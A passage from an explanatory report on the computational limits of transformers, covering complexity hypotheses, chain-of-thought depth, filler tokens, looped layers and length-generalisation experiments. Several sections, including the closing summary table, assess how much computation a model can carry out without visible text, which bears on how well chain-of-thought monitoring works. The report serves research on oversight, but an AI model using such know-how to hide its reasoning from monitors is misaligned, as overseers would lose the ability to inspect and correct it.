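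Other hypotheses were refuted around the same time. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that an Anthropic algorithm lowered the running-time exponent for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, from 2 to 1.9992. The exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network fell from 3 to 2.9995. Fischer's *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) then refuted a conjecture about finding tightly connected groups in a generalised kind of network, a result almost entirely due to AI.

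### Does attention still need quadratic time?

Because attention scores every pair of tokens, doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that for a text of n tokens, an algorithm can closely approximate the output in nearly linear time if the numbers in the attention computation stay well below √(log n). Once they reach about √(log n), no algorithm can do so in time n^(2−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) shows that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, but that no model running in time n^(2−ε) can if a standard conjecture holds. This limit covers replacements for attention such as Mamba, which runs in nearly linear time.

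Both results also follow from the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. Two vectors of zeros and ones are orthogonal if no coordinate is 1 in both, as with 1010 and 0101. The task is to decide whether two lists of n vectors contain an orthogonal pair, one vector from each list. The hypothesis is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm does this in time n^(2−ε) for vectors of length c log n.

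SETH implies the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. The reduction splits the variables of a k-SAT formula into two halves. If the formula has 40 variables, each half has 2²⁰ possible assignments, or about a million. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. With n variables, each list has N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so an algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair in N^(2−ε) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which SETH rules out.

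The reduction turns a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors into a fast one for satisfiability, but not the reverse. Chukhin notes that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to yield a faster one for orthogonal vectors, so the orthogonal vectors hypothesis remains open. The attention results can therefore rest on that hypothesis instead. Alman and Yu's argument already starts from orthogonal vectors. Alman and Song's uses the hardness of finding approximate nearest neighbours, and *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (Chen and Williams, 2019) proved that an algorithm much faster than quadratic for that kind of problem would give one for orthogonal vectors.

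But the hypothesis has less support than it had in September, because SETH was the main reason to believe it. The Hyperclique Hypothesis had offered a separate basis for the case of longer vectors, and Fischer's algorithm removed that as well. Researchers are looking for replacements:

- *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) points out that OpenAI's guarantee covers only clauses of fixed width. It derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a new hypothesis about a special family of satisfiability problems, but that hypothesis has had little time to attract attempts at refutation.
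- Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, turn to a conjecture from 1990, equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. That can replace ETH in many proofs, but it is too weak for the reduction above, which needs satisfiability to take nearly 2ⁿ steps.
- Chukhin proved an unconditional version for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates: they need at least n^(2−ε) gates to find an orthogonal pair when the vectors are somewhat longer than the hypothesis requires. These circuits cannot count, so the theorem doesn't cover soft attention or general algorithms.

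It would not be very surprising if the orthogonal vectors hypothesis also turned out to be false. Alman and Song's reduction would still be valid, but it would no longer show that fast attention is impossible.

### A refutation that changes nothing in practice

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main theorem's bound does only exhaustive search until the input reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Anthropic's approach does better, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of its type improves on the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm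 will never beat the solvers engineers already use.

This can happen because the O in the exponent of the running time hides a constant factor. If that constant were 1, the bound would drop below 2ⁿ at 65,536 variables, but if it were 10, the bound would do so only at about 2^20,500 variables.

A faster attention algorithm could matter just as little in practice. If someone lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, as happened with 3SUM, Alman and Song's lower bound would be false, but the saving on a text of a million tokens would be about 1%, before counting any overhead from the more complicated algorithm.

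## How much do written steps, filler tokens and repeated layers add?

The limits described so far apply to a model that answers after a single pass. A model with the same weights can do more if it writes intermediate steps, processes extra tokens that carry no information, or runs its layers several times before writing anything. Only written steps leave intermediate results in text, so how well monitoring can work depends partly on how much a model can do without them.

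### How a written token adds depth

In a single pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed at any earlier position, but nothing that layer 30 computes can reach layer 10. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in sequence, however many tokens it reads.

Writing a token removes this limit. The last layer determines the token, and on the next pass the first layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can run up to L(T + 1) layers in sequence. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 80,000 layers.

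Each generated token carries little information back to the model's first layer. Llama 3.1 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. Each of the model's internal vectors has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, or 131,072 bits in total. Later passes can also use the vectors at earlier positions, but only in layers above the ones that produced them, so a result that has to go back to the first layer must fit into tokens.

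Permutation tracking becomes easy when the model writes down the order after each move. For the five cups and the moves S, R, S, R from the earlier example, it writes BACDE, ACDEB, CADEB, ADEBC. Each pass only has to find the last order written and the next move, then look up the result. With 120 possible orders and two moves, the lookup table has 240 entries, however long the list of moves is.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine random rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote down the running result did well even with few layers. They also trained models to output the same running results without reading them back. Those models did not solve the task, so the written results did more than give the training process extra labels to learn from.

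### What each length of chain can compute

The power of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the length n of the input. If it grows only as log n, the model gains almost nothing. For example, a chain of ten tokens, each 0 or 1, has 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can examine all of them in parallel, checking whether each token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit reports its answer. With c log₂ n binary tokens there are n^c possible chains, which is still polynomial in n. Li and colleagues conclude that the model stays in TC0, assuming numbers with about log n bits and a fixed decimal point.

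In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had proved a slightly looser bound for chains of thought whose length grows logarithmically with the input. They said they hadn't identified any concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.

A chain that grows in proportion to n is much more useful. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that n + 1 steps are enough to recognise any regular language. The model writes the automaton's state after each symbol, as it does with the order of the cups. If TC0 and NC1 differ, there are regular languages that a single pass can't recognise.

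The hard part of the proof is finding the right input symbol. To apply the 500th move, a head must pick out exactly position 500, but averaging over positions produces only fractions such as 1/500. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. They place two numbers x and y in a vector with their negatives and normalise it:

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2(x² + y²)).

Multiplying x and y by the same positive number leaves φ unchanged, so φ(q/i, 1/i) equals φ(q, 1) whatever i is. This makes fractions from different positions comparable. The match between two whole numbers q and k is then

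φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise.

But the match is only slightly smaller, at about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³ for positions 1,000 and 1,001. The construction therefore needs idealised attention that puts all its weight on the highest score, and numbers whose precision grows with the input. The construction proves that n + 1 steps are enough in principle, but a real model would have to find positions some other way.

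### Simulating a computer by writing down what changed

Longer chains can simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, it follows fixed rules to write a symbol in that cell, move the head one cell left or right, and update its internal state.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, the transformer writes one token per machine step, recording only the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The model therefore has to work out what the current cell contains from these tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta break this into three operations: adding up the moves to locate the head, finding the last time it was there, and reading the symbol it wrote then.

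Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the log is "write X, move right; write Y, move right; write Z, move left". The head is now at cell 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote Y, so the current cell contains Y. If the head has never visited a cell, the model takes the symbol from the original input or treats the cell as blank.

Since t machine steps take t tokens, a transformer that writes a chain of polynomial length can solve every problem in P. An ordinary computer can also run such a transformer in polynomial time, so these transformers solve exactly the problems in P. That includes checking a sentence against any given grammar, which a single pass cannot do if TC0 ≠ P. With no limit on chain length, a transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that this holds even for soft attention with log n precision.

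Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by simulating circuits. Their transformer writes one token per gate, and its position vectors specify which gate comes next and where to find its inputs. A chain of T tokens can therefore evaluate any circuit with T gates. With chains of polynomial length, such transformers can solve the problems in a class called P/poly, which is a little larger than P because the position vectors can describe a different circuit for each input length. The construction needs only a fixed number of bits per value. In that setting the benefit of written steps doesn't depend on a conjecture, because a transformer that rounds after every addition provably cannot compute parity in a single pass but can with a chain.

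A polynomial number of steps can still be impractical. Merrill and Sabharwal show that about n² steps are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network with one-way links. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that could mean writing 100 million tokens. Their theorems also don't show that a model would learn to use its steps this well in training.

### Can a shorter chain do the same work?

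Every written token takes time and money, so developers have a reason to shorten chains of thought. A model with enough layers to combine a hundred moves of the cups in one pass needs to write down their order only once every hundred moves. A list of 1,024 moves then needs 11 written orders instead of 1,024. This removes most of what a monitor could have read, but the chain still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

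For some problems, this growth is unavoidable, at least in simplified transformers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves the following bounds for models in which each head attends to a single position. The bounds hold up to constant factors and don't depend on any unproven conjecture.

| Problem | Steps needed in the worst case | A chain that works |
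|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | Write the parity so far after each bit |
| Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers | N, even for the middle digit alone | About N log N steps, using a Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | List the smaller half in order |
| Finding a path through a network with V points and E one-way links | E log V | Search outwards from the starting point |

The proof extends Hahn's argument about hard attention. Fixing a small fraction of the input symbols leaves every vector dependent on only a few of the others. Each written token then depends on a limited number of input symbols, and fixing those determines the token. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 symbols are still free, and that determining each written token requires fixing 20 more. After a chain of ten tokens, 700 symbols remain free, but changing them can't affect the chain or the answer. Flipping any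 one of them changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong. Only a chain that grows in proportion to the input's length can avoid this.

Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on these tasks. For parity on strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded when the chain kept only every second or third running parity, but not when it left out many more. On networks of 5 to 35 points, models that wrote out the search were always right, while models without a chain did better than chance only on the smallest networks. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote chains for parity and multiplication whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

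But the theorem doesn't cover soft attention. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network computes parity without written steps, although training doesn't find weights like theirs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve any of these problems with a much shorter chain. If so, the amount of visible reasoning would depend less on the size of the task than their bounds suggest.

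A theorem from November 2026 deals with all problems at once. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write CoT(r(n)) for the class of problems that transformers can solve with at most a constant times r(n) written steps. They proved that

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for every ε > 0 and every reasonably well-behaved r(n) that is at least n. The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything on the left and something more. For example, some problem is solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with any constant multiple of n.

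The proof starts from a result about ordinary computers, the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which implies that a Turing machine can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³. A Turing machine can simulate t transformer steps in at most t³ steps of its own, and a transformer can simulate a Turing machine step for step. It follows that t⁹ written steps are more powerful than t. Le and colleagues then narrow this enormous gap by padding the input:

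1. Suppose that increasing the number of steps from r to r^(1+ε) never helped.
2. Take any problem solvable with r^(1+2ε) steps, and add blanks to its input until the same number of steps is only r^(1+ε) for the new, longer input.
3. By the assumption, some transformer solves the padded problem with only r steps for that longer length.
4. Another transformer can take the original input, write the blanks itself and then continue in the same way. In terms of the original length, it needs no more than r^(1+ε) steps in total.

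So if r^(1+ε) steps were no better than r, then r^(1+2ε) steps would be no better either. Each repetition of the argument doubles the part of the exponent above 1, so ten repetitions would raise an exponent of 1.01 past 9, which contradicts the earlier result.

This rules out any general method for compressing chains of thought from n^1.01 steps to a constant multiple of n, even with a larger model, because CoT(r(n)) includes transformers of every fixed size. The theorem assumes log n precision, attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, generalised layer normalisation, and position vectors that can include the input's length.

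This result needs no unproved conjecture, although the theory usually relies on them. It also applies to models that write nothing, since zero steps is within any budget. Some problems therefore provably need more than a single pass but can be solved with n^1.01 steps. The result is limited, however. These problems may be hard for a single pass because of the total amount of work they need, rather than because their steps must happen in order. If the vectors could grow with the input, the question would again depend on whether TC0 equals P.

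Le and colleagues don't identify any concrete problem that resists compression, and their theorem ignores constant factors. Even n^1.01 is only about 15% more than n when n is a million. If a developer halved the length of every chain that current models write, the theorem would still hold, so a monitor can't use it to predict how much reasoning to expect on any particular task.

### Filler tokens add width

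Filler tokens are meaningless extra tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. The dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they cannot carry a result back to the first layer. They therefore don't lengthen the longest sequence of dependent operations, but they give the model more vectors to process in parallel. A question of n tokens involves about n² attention scores in each layer, and adding n² dots raises this to about n⁴.

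*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) points out that adding filler tokens makes the circuit that simulates the transformer larger but no deeper. The model therefore stays in TC0 with any polynomial number of filler tokens.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn to use the extra room that filler dots provide. Their main task was a version of 3SUM. Given a list of entries such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, the model had to decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. A list of 12 entries has 220 triples but only 66 pairs. A model can use one dot per pair to add the two entries and check whether a third completes the sum, then check at the end whether there was a match at any dot.

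The models had four layers and 34 million parameters, and they trained on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, models with filler tokens were right every time. Models that had to answer immediately reached 66% accuracy, close to chance, even though they trained for five times as many passes through the data. Both kinds could learn the task on lists of six.

To check that the model was using the dots for relevant computation, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% at about 60% of the original number. So the vectors at those positions contained useful intermediate results, although the visible text was only dots.

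Pfau and colleagues interpret the gap between the two kinds of model as a difference in expressivity, but that may be wrong at this scale. They mention other researchers' rough calculation, which suggests that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle 3SUM on lists of up to 10,000 entries. If so, weights that solve lists of 12 in a single pass probably exist, and the filler tokens made a solution easier to learn. The result is much the same for a monitor, because the model does more hidden work when it has filler tokens.

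Filler can include text repeated from the question. In another task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but every entry had been shifted by an amount that appeared only at the end of the input. The filler mixed dots with digits from the question. The model reached 93.6% accuracy with this filler, compared with 78.7% when it answered immediately and 95.1% when it wrote out a chain of thought. A model that restates a question before answering could gain computation in the same way.

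Learning to use the dots was difficult. The 3SUM models succeeded only when half of their training examples contained a written chain of thought that listed the pair sums, which is the computation a model can do in parallel across the dots. Models trained on filler alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than models without it. Pfau and colleagues also tried more natural chains of thought, in which later steps depended on earlier results, but in eight of nine runs these did not help the models learn to use dots. Since human reasoning usually has this step-by-step form, ordinary text may not teach the skill well. Commercial models of the time gained nothing from filler tokens on standard tests, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler raises accuracy in two newer open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

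Filler tokens can't replace a chain of thought on some tasks, even within TC0. Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer needs more than any polynomial number of filler dots to compute the parity of N bits, whereas N written steps are enough. In their experiments, dots also helped far less than writing out parities, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits.

### Repeating the layers

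A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. This adds depth, as writing out steps does, but each round passes entire vectors to the next and produces no text. Merrill and Sabharwal's design for regular languages, described earlier, works this way, so it could track the cups without writing down their order.

Loops and filler tokens complement each other, because loops add depth and filler adds width. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly what the two can do together. For models with filler but no loops, it restates a 2025 result by London and Kanade that, with polynomially many filler tokens, transformers with a fixed number of bits per value solve exactly the problems in AC0, and those with log n bits solve exactly the problems in TC0. Without filler, TC0 is only an upper bound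 for a transformer whose vectors have a fixed length, because n² attention scores may be too few for some problems in the class.

If the model also repeats its layers about (log n)^d times, these classes become ACᵈ and TCᵈ, which allow circuits whose depth grows as (log n)^d. For a million tokens, (log₂ n)² is about 400 repetitions. TC¹ includes everything in NC¹, so it includes tracking five cups. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the TCᵈ result in 2025 for attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, and Svete and colleagues extended it to soft attention and lower precision.

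Together, the classes for all values of d make up NC, the problems that a computer with polynomially many parallel processors can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log n. Most theorists think that some problems in P are outside NC. One candidate is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, where each gate may depend on the one before it. If they are right, a looped transformer would need many more rounds for such problems. But if the number of rounds could grow polynomially, it should be able to solve these problems too, by evaluating one layer of gates in each round. Hidden computation would then be as powerful as a polynomial chain of thought.

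Svete and colleagues also show which details of a transformer affect these results. With enough filler, it makes no difference whether attention is soft or averages over the highest-scoring positions, whether the vectors get longer, or whether precision grows faster than log n. Each position needs at least about log n bits in total, or the model cannot tell the positions apart. Beyond that, the class of problems the model can solve depends on the number of rounds and on whether precision grows with the input. The theory therefore depends less on modelling details than the varied results for single passes might suggest. However, the constructions can use a different transformer for each input length, and the soft-attention versions sharpen their attention by an amount that depends on that length.

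Diffusion language models fill in many tokens in parallel over several rounds, and some can replace tokens they have already produced. According to *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), polynomially many revisions of a fixed number of tokens are enough to solve every problem in NC1. These revisions are written out as tokens, but a person who sees only the final text would miss nearly all of that computation.

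The last column of the table below shows only whether intermediate results appear in text. Results that do appear may still be hard to understand, because a written step in these proofs can be an arbitrary code for a machine's state or the value of a single gate. The classes assume log n precision unless otherwise noted in the table.

| What the model may use | What it can compute | Can a person read the added computation? |
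|---|---|---|
| A single pass | Only problems in TC0 | No, nothing appears before the answer |
| About log n written steps | Still only problems in TC0 | Yes, but there is little to read |
| About n written steps | All regular languages and more, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Yes |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P | Yes, if anyone can read that much |
| Unlimited written steps | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Yes, with the same difficulty |
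| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC0, or AC0 with a fixed number of bits | No |
| About log n repetitions of the layers | All regular languages and more | No |
| Filler tokens and about (log n)^d repetitions | Exactly TCᵈ, or ACᵈ with a fixed number of bits | No |
| Polynomially many revisions of a few tokens | At least NC1 | Only if someone saves every version |

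## Do trained models run into the limits that the theory predicts?

The results so far describe what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. Training might not find those weights, and real inputs might be too short for a limit to matter. To find out, researchers have trained networks on precisely defined tasks and tested them on inputs longer than those used in training.

### An early test against the Chomsky hierarchy

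In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks of several designs on 15 tasks. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 500. The networks had to answer without reading back their own output. A design passed a task if its best run got at least 90% of the output symbols right on the longer inputs.

| Task | Level in the hierarchy | Chance | Recurrent network | Transformer |
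|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the first and last symbols match? | Regular (lowest) | 50% | 100% | 96% |
| Parity | Regular | 50% | 100% | 52% |
| Adding and multiplying remainders | Regular | 20% | 100% | 24% |
| Reversing a string | Context-free | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Sorting symbols from a small alphabet | Context-sensitive | 20% | 28% | 92% |

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. The simplest recurrent network passed all the regular tasks and none of the others, as the Chomsky hierarchy suggests. Transformers failed most of the regular tasks but could sort, a task much higher in the hierarchy. Sorting symbols from a small alphabet only requires counting how often each symbol appears, which attention does well.

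Circuit classes don't explain these results either, because TC0 includes parity and string reversal, and transformers failed at both. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the failures came from the position vectors, which take unfamiliar values on inputs longer than those in training. They also cautioned that the failures don't rule out a setting of the weights that would work.

### Why training misses functions that depend on every symbol

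Hahn and Rofin give a more specific explanation for parity in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* Flipping one of n input bits changes the output of soft attention by only about 1/n, but it reverses the correct answer. To compute parity, the network has to amplify that change, using either large weights or layer normalisation, which magnifies small differences when the numbers in a vector are close together. Both methods make the network's output very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

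Hahn and Rofin measure this by changing the weights θ slightly, in a random direction Δ, and averaging the squared change in the output T over all inputs x:

sharpness = average of (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))².

Suppose the correct outputs are +1 and −1, and define a network's sharpness as the mean squared change in its output when its weights are randomly perturbed by a fixed amount. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a wide enough transformer computes a function exactly, then on long inputs its sharpness is at least about the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length n. For parity this bound is 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. The bound holds however small the perturbation, once the inputs are long enough. For majority, the average sensitivity grows only as √n, so the bound shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer.

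Weights that compute parity therefore sit in a very narrow valley of the training loss. Even if training gets close to them, a small remaining error will make the answers wrong on long enough inputs.

In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the mean and the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. Some networks still learned parity at a fixed length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the loss dropped suddenly at the same time as sharpness jumped.

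Writing intermediate steps removes the problem, because each new running parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit. Sharpness stayed low in networks that did this, even at lengths around 300. Transformers also easily learn sparse parity, which depends on only a few fixed positions in the input.

But transformers can fail even on tasks with low sensitivity. In one such task, the model reads a string of a's, b's and e's and decides whether the last symbol other than e is a b. In a random string only the last few symbols matter, yet transformers that learn this task on short strings fail on longer ones.

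### Predicting which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Length generalisation means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, predict it by asking whether someone can write the task as a program in a small language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. For example, this program recognises balanced brackets:

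```
opens(i)  = number of "(" up to position i
closes(i) = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)    = closes(i) > opens(i)
errors(i) = number of positions up to i where bad is true
Accept if, at the end, errors = 0 and opens = closes
```

On the string `)(`, the final counts are equal, but the first position is bad, so the program rejects the string.

C-RASP has no operation for checking whether a count is even. Huang and colleagues extended it so that programs can look back a fixed distance and use a position's remainder after division by a fixed number, but they proved that the extended version still has no program for parity. It also has no program for the task about the last symbol other than e.

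Copying an arbitrary string is also impossible, because a program can carry only a fixed number of counts from the first half of its input to the second. Each count takes about log N bits, so for large N the counts can't hold the N bits needed to describe an arbitrary N-bit string. Copying is possible if no symbol repeats, because the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and write the one that follows it there.

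Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. For each maximum length n, the learner considers the transformers that are right on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is nearly the simplest, as measured by layers, heads, precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If one simple algorithm works at every length, the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one fails on some training input once n is large enough, so beyond some length N₀ only correct algorithms remain.

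This result doesn't guarantee how actual models will behave, because real training uses only a sample of inputs and doesn't search for the simplest solution. Huang and colleagues also don't provide a practical estimate of N₀. But their experiments matched the theory closely. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The transformers generalised on the 13 of 17 regular languages that had programs and failed on the other four. The results on eight algorithmic tasks, including copying and addition, also fit the predictions. Huang and colleagues chose these tasks partly because they could settle whether a program exists for each, so the tasks may not be representative.

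*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with programs and fell as strings got longer for the others. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of.

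### Does large-scale pretraining remove the limits?

Most of these experiments used small networks that had learned only one task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested the same theory on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion. A C-RASP program can find what followed the first occurrence of a repeated symbol, but not what followed the last. The theory also predicts that looking to the left of a symbol is exactly as hard as looking to the right.

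The theory predicted performance poorly on short strings of 10 to 50 tokens. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although this should be hard in theory, and struggled to retrieve the token after a symbol's first occurrence, which should be easy. They were consistently better at retrieving the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left, probably because training on ordinary text gives them more practice at predicting what comes next.

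The predicted weakness appeared on longer inputs. When the models copied about 500 tokens of meaningless pseudo-Latin, their errors mostly began at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different places. Extra training on the retrieval tasks removed the difference between leftward and rightward retrieval where the theory guarantees length generalisation, but it did not overcome the limits on the other tasks.

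*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The fewer symbols they flipped, the worse the models copied the string. This makes sense if a model finds its place by searching the string for the last few symbols it wrote, because in a repetitive string those symbols appear in many places.

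Wen and colleagues then changed how the model represents position. Their method gives each token a row and a column, so the model can copy just by reading from the same column of the row above. One-layer transformers that used this method copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length. The copying limit therefore depends on the position vectors, and a fairly small change to the design can remove it.

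### How trained models track permutations

The theory predicts that tracking five objects needs more layers as the list of moves grows, while a fixed number of layers is enough for three. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) mainly used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and trained it to give the order of the objects after every move in lists of 100 moves.

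To identify the algorithm the model used, they ran it on two lists of moves that differed only in the first, copied internal vectors from one run into the other, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the model applied one move per layer, information about the first move would travel forward one position per layer. If it merged neighbouring moves in pairs, the number of moves combined would double with each layer. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the order of the objects from each layer's vectors.

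Both methods gave evidence of pairwise merging. Some models used only merging, while others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was equivalent to an even or odd number of swaps, then used merging to narrow down the remaining possibilities. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different strategies.

Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of step-by-step simulation, and they didn't find the constant-depth shortcut even for three objects. So trained models used the same methods for three and five objects, although the two cases belong to different classes in theory. Merging 100 moves takes only seven rounds, so a model with enough layers doesn't need the shortcut at this length.

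The models tracked the objects almost perfectly up to roughly the length they were trained on, then their accuracy fell steeply. Those that used only merging generally stayed accurate for longer.

The models that started with even and odd swaps had in effect learned parity over 100 moves in a single pass. Training them on the answer after every move may have helped by letting them learn short cases first. Small transformers in an earlier experiment had failed to track five objects even with this kind of training. That failure may therefore have been due to the training set-up or too few layers.

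### When does writing out the steps help?

If the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out in a single pass, a model that answers directly should do worse on problems that need more steps, and writing the steps down should help. Kurtulush (2026) tested this on three open models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. The test used 800 questions each from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science questions), plus 164 programming tasks from HumanEval.

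Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the model has to write a program. With a chain of thought, the limit was 2,048 tokens. Each cell below gives accuracy for direct answers first, then with a chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
| MATH | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
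| MMLU | 74% → 79% | 69% → 71% | 82% → 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| HumanEval | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

The gains from a chain of thought were largest in mathematics. When Qwen-2.5-32B answered directly, it solved 54% of one-step GSM8K problems and 18% of those with four to six steps. With a chain of thought, it solved over 91% of both. The gains were about as large when the names and numbers in the problems were changed, so the models weren't just recalling answers.

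Kurtulush had predicted that writing out reasoning would lower scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where questions seem to need few dependent steps, but it made little difference. An early draft reported lower scores because the scoring program took the first standalone capital letter in a response as the answer, so it scored a response that discussed options A to D in order as "A". After the correction, the only clear drop was for Qwen-2.5-7B on programming, which Kurtulush could not explain.

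The paper's theoretical explanation is much weaker than its measurements. It is motivated by Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem on function composition, but by Kurtulush's own calculation that theorem would apply to Qwen-2.5-7B only on prompts of more than 10^(10^34) tokens. The paper also classifies GSM8K as P-complete, meaning among the hardest problems in P. P-completeness applies to tasks whose size can grow without limit, but GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, and a constant-depth circuit can do eight arithmetic operations in a row.

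Kurtulush also misreads Hahn's theorem on hard attention as proof that no transformer can compute parity at any scale, and uses this reading to support classifying ARC-Challenge questions as "sparse parity". Real models use soft attention, which can compute parity, and sparse parity is easy for transformers to learn. Even if the theorem did apply, the test results would contradict the argument. A model that couldn't compute parity in a single pass should do badly on such questions when it answers directly and much better when it writes out its steps, but these models scored 82% to 95% directly and gained almost nothing from writing out their steps.

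The main finding still holds, because it rests on the measured drop in accuracy and not on the parity argument. But the drop has more ordinary explanations than a provable limit. If a model gets each unwritten step right 70% of the time, it will get six in a row right only 12% of the time. A longer response also gives the model more computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of reading back written results. The study is good evidence that these models are unreliable when they do several dependent steps without writing them out, but it doesn't show that better training couldn't fix this.

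### The order of difficulty is more reliable than the thresholds

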